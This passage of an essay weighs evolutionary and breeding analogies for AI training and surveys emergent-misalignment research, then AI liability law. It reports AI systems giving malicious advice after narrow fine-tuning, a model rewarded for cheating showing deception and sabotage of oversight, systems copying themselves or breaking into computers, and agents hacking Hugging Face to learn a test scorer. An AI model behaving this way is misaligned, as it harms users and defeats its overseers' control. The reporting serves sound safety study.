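Yudkowsky and Soares grant that training and evolution differ in more than how much information each can store. Models learn from human text and artificial tasks, whereas humans evolved in bands of hunter-gatherers. They also think our small genome helped make people kind. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that made them really care about their friends were a simpler solution than detailed instructions for when to pretend. A large network has room for those instructions. It can predict what a loyal friend would say without being loyal, just as it can write dialogue for a drunk character without being drunk.

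Yudkowsky and Soares use the similarities to predict unintended drives, and the differences to predict that those drives won't be kind. These two uses are compatible if the first depends only on what the processes share, though together they may look like choosing whichever comparison gives the gloomier answer. The second prediction is more speculative, because it rests on a guess about why people came to value friendship. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that biologists have no complete theory of this, and they recommend caution with biological analogies in general. They also expect any method of growing a superintelligence to go wrong somehow, including methods with no parallel in biology, so the comparison with evolution illustrates their case more than it supports it.

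### Two learners or one?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that human evolution is such poor evidence about AI training that we should stop using it. He points out that two processes shape people. Natural selection shaped the brain's learning machinery and its basic rewards, and each brain then learns during its own lifetime, guided by those rewards. Someone who grows up near a sweet shop has sweets in her training environment, so her love of them shows that two learners of the same kind turn out differently when trained in different environments. It doesn't show what happens when a creature finishes training in one environment and then moves to another. Developers worry about that second case, in which a finished model meets a situation that its training didn't cover.

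Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities quickly outgrow the methods that kept it safe, much as human technology took off while our genes hardly changed. Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which preserves some of what each generation learns. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, and in most animals all that learning is lost when the animal dies. If culture saves even one part in 10,000, it passes the equivalent of more than 100,000 updates to the next generation in the time that natural selection takes to make one small change.

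The rate of two updates a second is a guess, but the argument would hold even if it were far off. AI developers have no such waste to eliminate, because gradient descent stores what a model learns in parameters that they keep. A leap like the one humans made, for the same reason, therefore seems unlikely. Pope accepts that progress could speed up for other reasons, for example if AI systems did much of the research on AI.

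The squirrel example is a bigger problem for Pope's argument than the sweet shop is. Squirrels hide nuts by instinct, so natural selection shaped the behaviour itself, much as gradient descent shapes a model's behaviour. Part of our liking for sugar is inborn too. The squirrel example therefore shows that a process which rewards results can produce a crude urge instead of an understanding of the purpose. It doesn't show how often gradient descent will do this, or how badly such an urge will misfire in a new situation. Researchers can find that out only by studying trained models.

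### Is breeding a better comparison?

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares accept that comparing training to a biological process can be useful, but they would compare it to selective breeding instead of natural selection. Developers choose a model's training data and which behavior to reward, as breeders choose which dogs have puppies. On this view, dogs should be judged by how well they get on with people, which is what people bred them for, and not by how single-mindedly they pursue descendants. Breeding has worked fairly well by that standard, since dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked.

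Gradient descent also has advantages over breeding. It doesn't have to wait for a useful variation to appear, and a language model can represent a complicated idea such as human welfare, which no dog's genome contains. But a model that understands an idea may not act on it, and breeders get only the traits they select for. A superhumanly intelligent dog might be perfectly affectionate and still look for better owners than us. Flattery, too, was exactly what developers had rewarded. So the breeding comparison doesn't refute the argument about proxies, but it draws attention to how well people choose the rewards.

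The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use a comparison with domestication to answer a different argument. It concerns competition among whole models, not what happens inside a training run. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that:

1. Competition between companies and between armies meets Lewontin's three conditions, because AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy the successful ones.
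2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.
3. Therefore, AI systems will tend to become selfish.

Boudry and Friederich accept the first premise, but dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions and has produced many meek and obedient animals. The second premise is true of blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, but the first premise doesn't establish that selection among AI systems is blind. Hendrycks's argument therefore uses "natural selection" in two senses.

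Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous. They also warn that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe. An army could select AI systems for their ability to kill, as some breeders have selected dogs for aggression.

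Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an intelligent AI might work out what its developers were selecting for and pretend to have it. They reply that an AI would pretend only if it were already selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring to someone who thinks selfish behaviour could have another source, such as the training text. They set that possibility aside because it wouldn't involve natural selection.

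### Who controls the copying?

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the comparison with domestication is too comforting. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the standard for selection and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they do neither. One ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved without anyone intending it.

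Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether they can control a cow, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which human control depends on. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, and a system that writes code and uses the internet has many more ways to cause trouble.

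The three scientists also point out that anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, so the situation is more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers were still breeding crops even though they had no central plan. If some users select models for deception or for keeping people hooked, he blames those users, as we blame tobacco companies for designing addictive cigarettes. His reply shows that such selection isn't blind, but not that the resulting models would be harmless.

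They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly picks a coding program from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry counts it as breeding because people chose the coding tests that determine which versions have descendants.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeding itself can go wrong, because developers judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour and can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something terrible in one conversation out of a million. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss the problem 99 per cent of the time. If the public then held 100 million conversations with the model, the failure would happen about 100 times.

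Boudry accepts in *What Does AI Want?* that this is a risk, but says that breeders always worked this way, since until recently they knew nothing about genes. That precedent doesn't make the risk small, because a company can give a flawed model to millions of people on the same day, whereas a dog breeder's mistake affects one litter at first.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not cause this behaviour, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Both sides want to prevent AI from copying itself outside human control, and they disagree mainly about how close that is to happening. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators can do little with the distinction between breeders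 and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The distinction may also become harder to draw. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will at first decide which systems get computing power, even after AI systems begin to design their successors.

If copies of a model vary, compete and reproduce without supervision, evolutionary theory predicts that the ones hardest to remove will spread. This is the only risk that depends on the theory, and the prediction holds even if training involves no selection.

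### Bad advice and broad misbehaviour

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry observes that dogs still have some wolf traits despite breeding, and that domestic cattle still kick when frightened. He sees less reason to expect such instincts in AI systems, because they have no wild ancestors. But they do have a history, because they began by learning to predict human writing, which includes a great deal about villains.

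In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also had GPT-4o write bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 examples from each. They asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical. A model trained on bad advice about cars, when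 asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on good advice in the same subjects did not become misaligned.

| What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice in one subject | Broad misalignment |
| Did the same to a model without safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice | Broad misalignment |
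| Rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Fine-tuned on data that people had written | Broad misalignment only if the model was slightly misaligned before, or slightly incoherent afterwards |
| Fine-tuned on 200 harmless examples after the insecure code | The misalignment disappeared |

The third row is especially informative. Fine-tuning shows a model thousands of complete bad answers, which might have conveyed a general maliciousness. In reinforcement learning the model receives only a score for each answer, which contains far less information. Wang and colleagues concluded that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already had a representation of it.

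They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the numbers inside a model into a large set of separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had increased most after training on bad advice and tested what each one did by strengthening it. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. Strengthening the most powerful one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some of the models that reason in writing before they answer mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

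Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where persona features come from. Strengthening single features in four open-weight models produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. The researchers who fine-tuned the models on bad advice hadn't written those stories, which came from people who weren't trying to train a model.

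This suggests an explanation that doesn't involve evolution. A network can fit the bad advice by learning many separate falsehoods or by moving towards a character who gives bad advice, and the second may be easier because pretraining has already supplied the character. In the terms used earlier, the fine-tuned model has an inductive bias towards the general solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow task equally well without the broad harm, but found no strong example. But they could partly predict how a fine-tuned model would score on individual questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning.

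The same data can also have very different side effects depending on the fine-tuning settings that engineers choose. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters and LoRA, a method that trains an adapter and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The adapter's "rank" limits how complicated the change can be. As the researchers raised the rank, the share of misaligned answers among coherent prose answers fell from 15.8 to 3.1 per cent. When they fine-tuned all the parameters, it was at most 1.8 per cent.

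Filtering training data may not be enough to prevent misalignment. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666 or 911, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned.

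These experiments support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, and they are more direct evidence than a comparison with squirrels. They give less support to the rest of the argument. The misaligned models behaved like familiar human villains, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange goals that would seem pointless to us. A little further training removed the misbehaviour, as far as the tests could detect. Answering a question maliciously is also different from pursuing a goal over months.

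Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue the kind of story they are in and have no interests of their own. The persona findings fit this quite well. But a model that plays a villain can still do damage if it controls a computer, and Boudry grants that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. Several commenters on his essay brought up an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scorer worked. This kind of explanation doesn't require a survival instinct or a history of natural selection.

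### "Grown, not built"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that generative AI systems are grown more than they are built, crediting the saying to his co-founder Chris Olah. Another co-founder, Jack Clark, made the same comparison in a speech later that year. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI is "grown rather than crafted", and use the phrase to argue that companies should stop developing such systems. Anthropic continues to develop them and studies what training has produced inside them. People who agree that AI is grown can therefore still disagree about what to do.

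It does convey that people can make something without understanding it. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that engineers train to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes. To their surprise, it also learns to drive, and they don't know why.

He likes that "grow" can describe what either the plant or the gardener does, so the metaphor leaves room for the people involved. His main reservation is that it doesn't specify what is unknown. He now prefers to say directly that engineers know what they trained a model to do, but not always why or how it does other things. This wording is hardly longer, and it is less likely to suggest that nobody was in charge.

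The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to biological metaphors for engineered systems because engineering "gives us a different kind of responsibility" from any we have towards evolution. Her point is a good one, but it applies more to comparisons with natural selection, for which nobody is responsible, than to comparisons with growing crops. People are regularly held responsible for what they grow. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous. A breeder who sold such potatoes without testing them would be to blame, even though no breeder designed the poison.

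Whether a developer is to blame for a model's behaviour depends more on what the developer could have foreseen and prevented than on who wrote the behaviour. Before 2025, a company might reasonably have been surprised that training on insecure code made a model recommend crime. Now that several teams have reported the effect, a company that fine-tunes a model on faulty data has a reason to test the model on unrelated questions, even if the company doesn't know which parameters are responsible. If it can't test for a serious failure it has reason to expect, that uncertainty is a reason to delay the release.

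### The law on behaviour nobody wrote

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court deciding whether a product was defective has to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so the manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that no one programmed the behaviour.

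If a model's technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume the defect, provided the injured person shows that it is likely. But a maker can usually escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. Because this test depends on general knowledge rather than the company's own, published research on emergent misalignment would probably make the defence harder to use. Courts have not yet applied the directive to a language model, because it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

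In the United States, the best-known case concerns Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google in 2024, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of the chatbots and killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

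That distinction let the case go forward without anyone establishing who, if anyone, was the author of the chatbot's words. Garcia could base her claims on decisions people at the company had made, whatever training had contributed to the conversations. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective, and Conway's ruling does not bind other courts.
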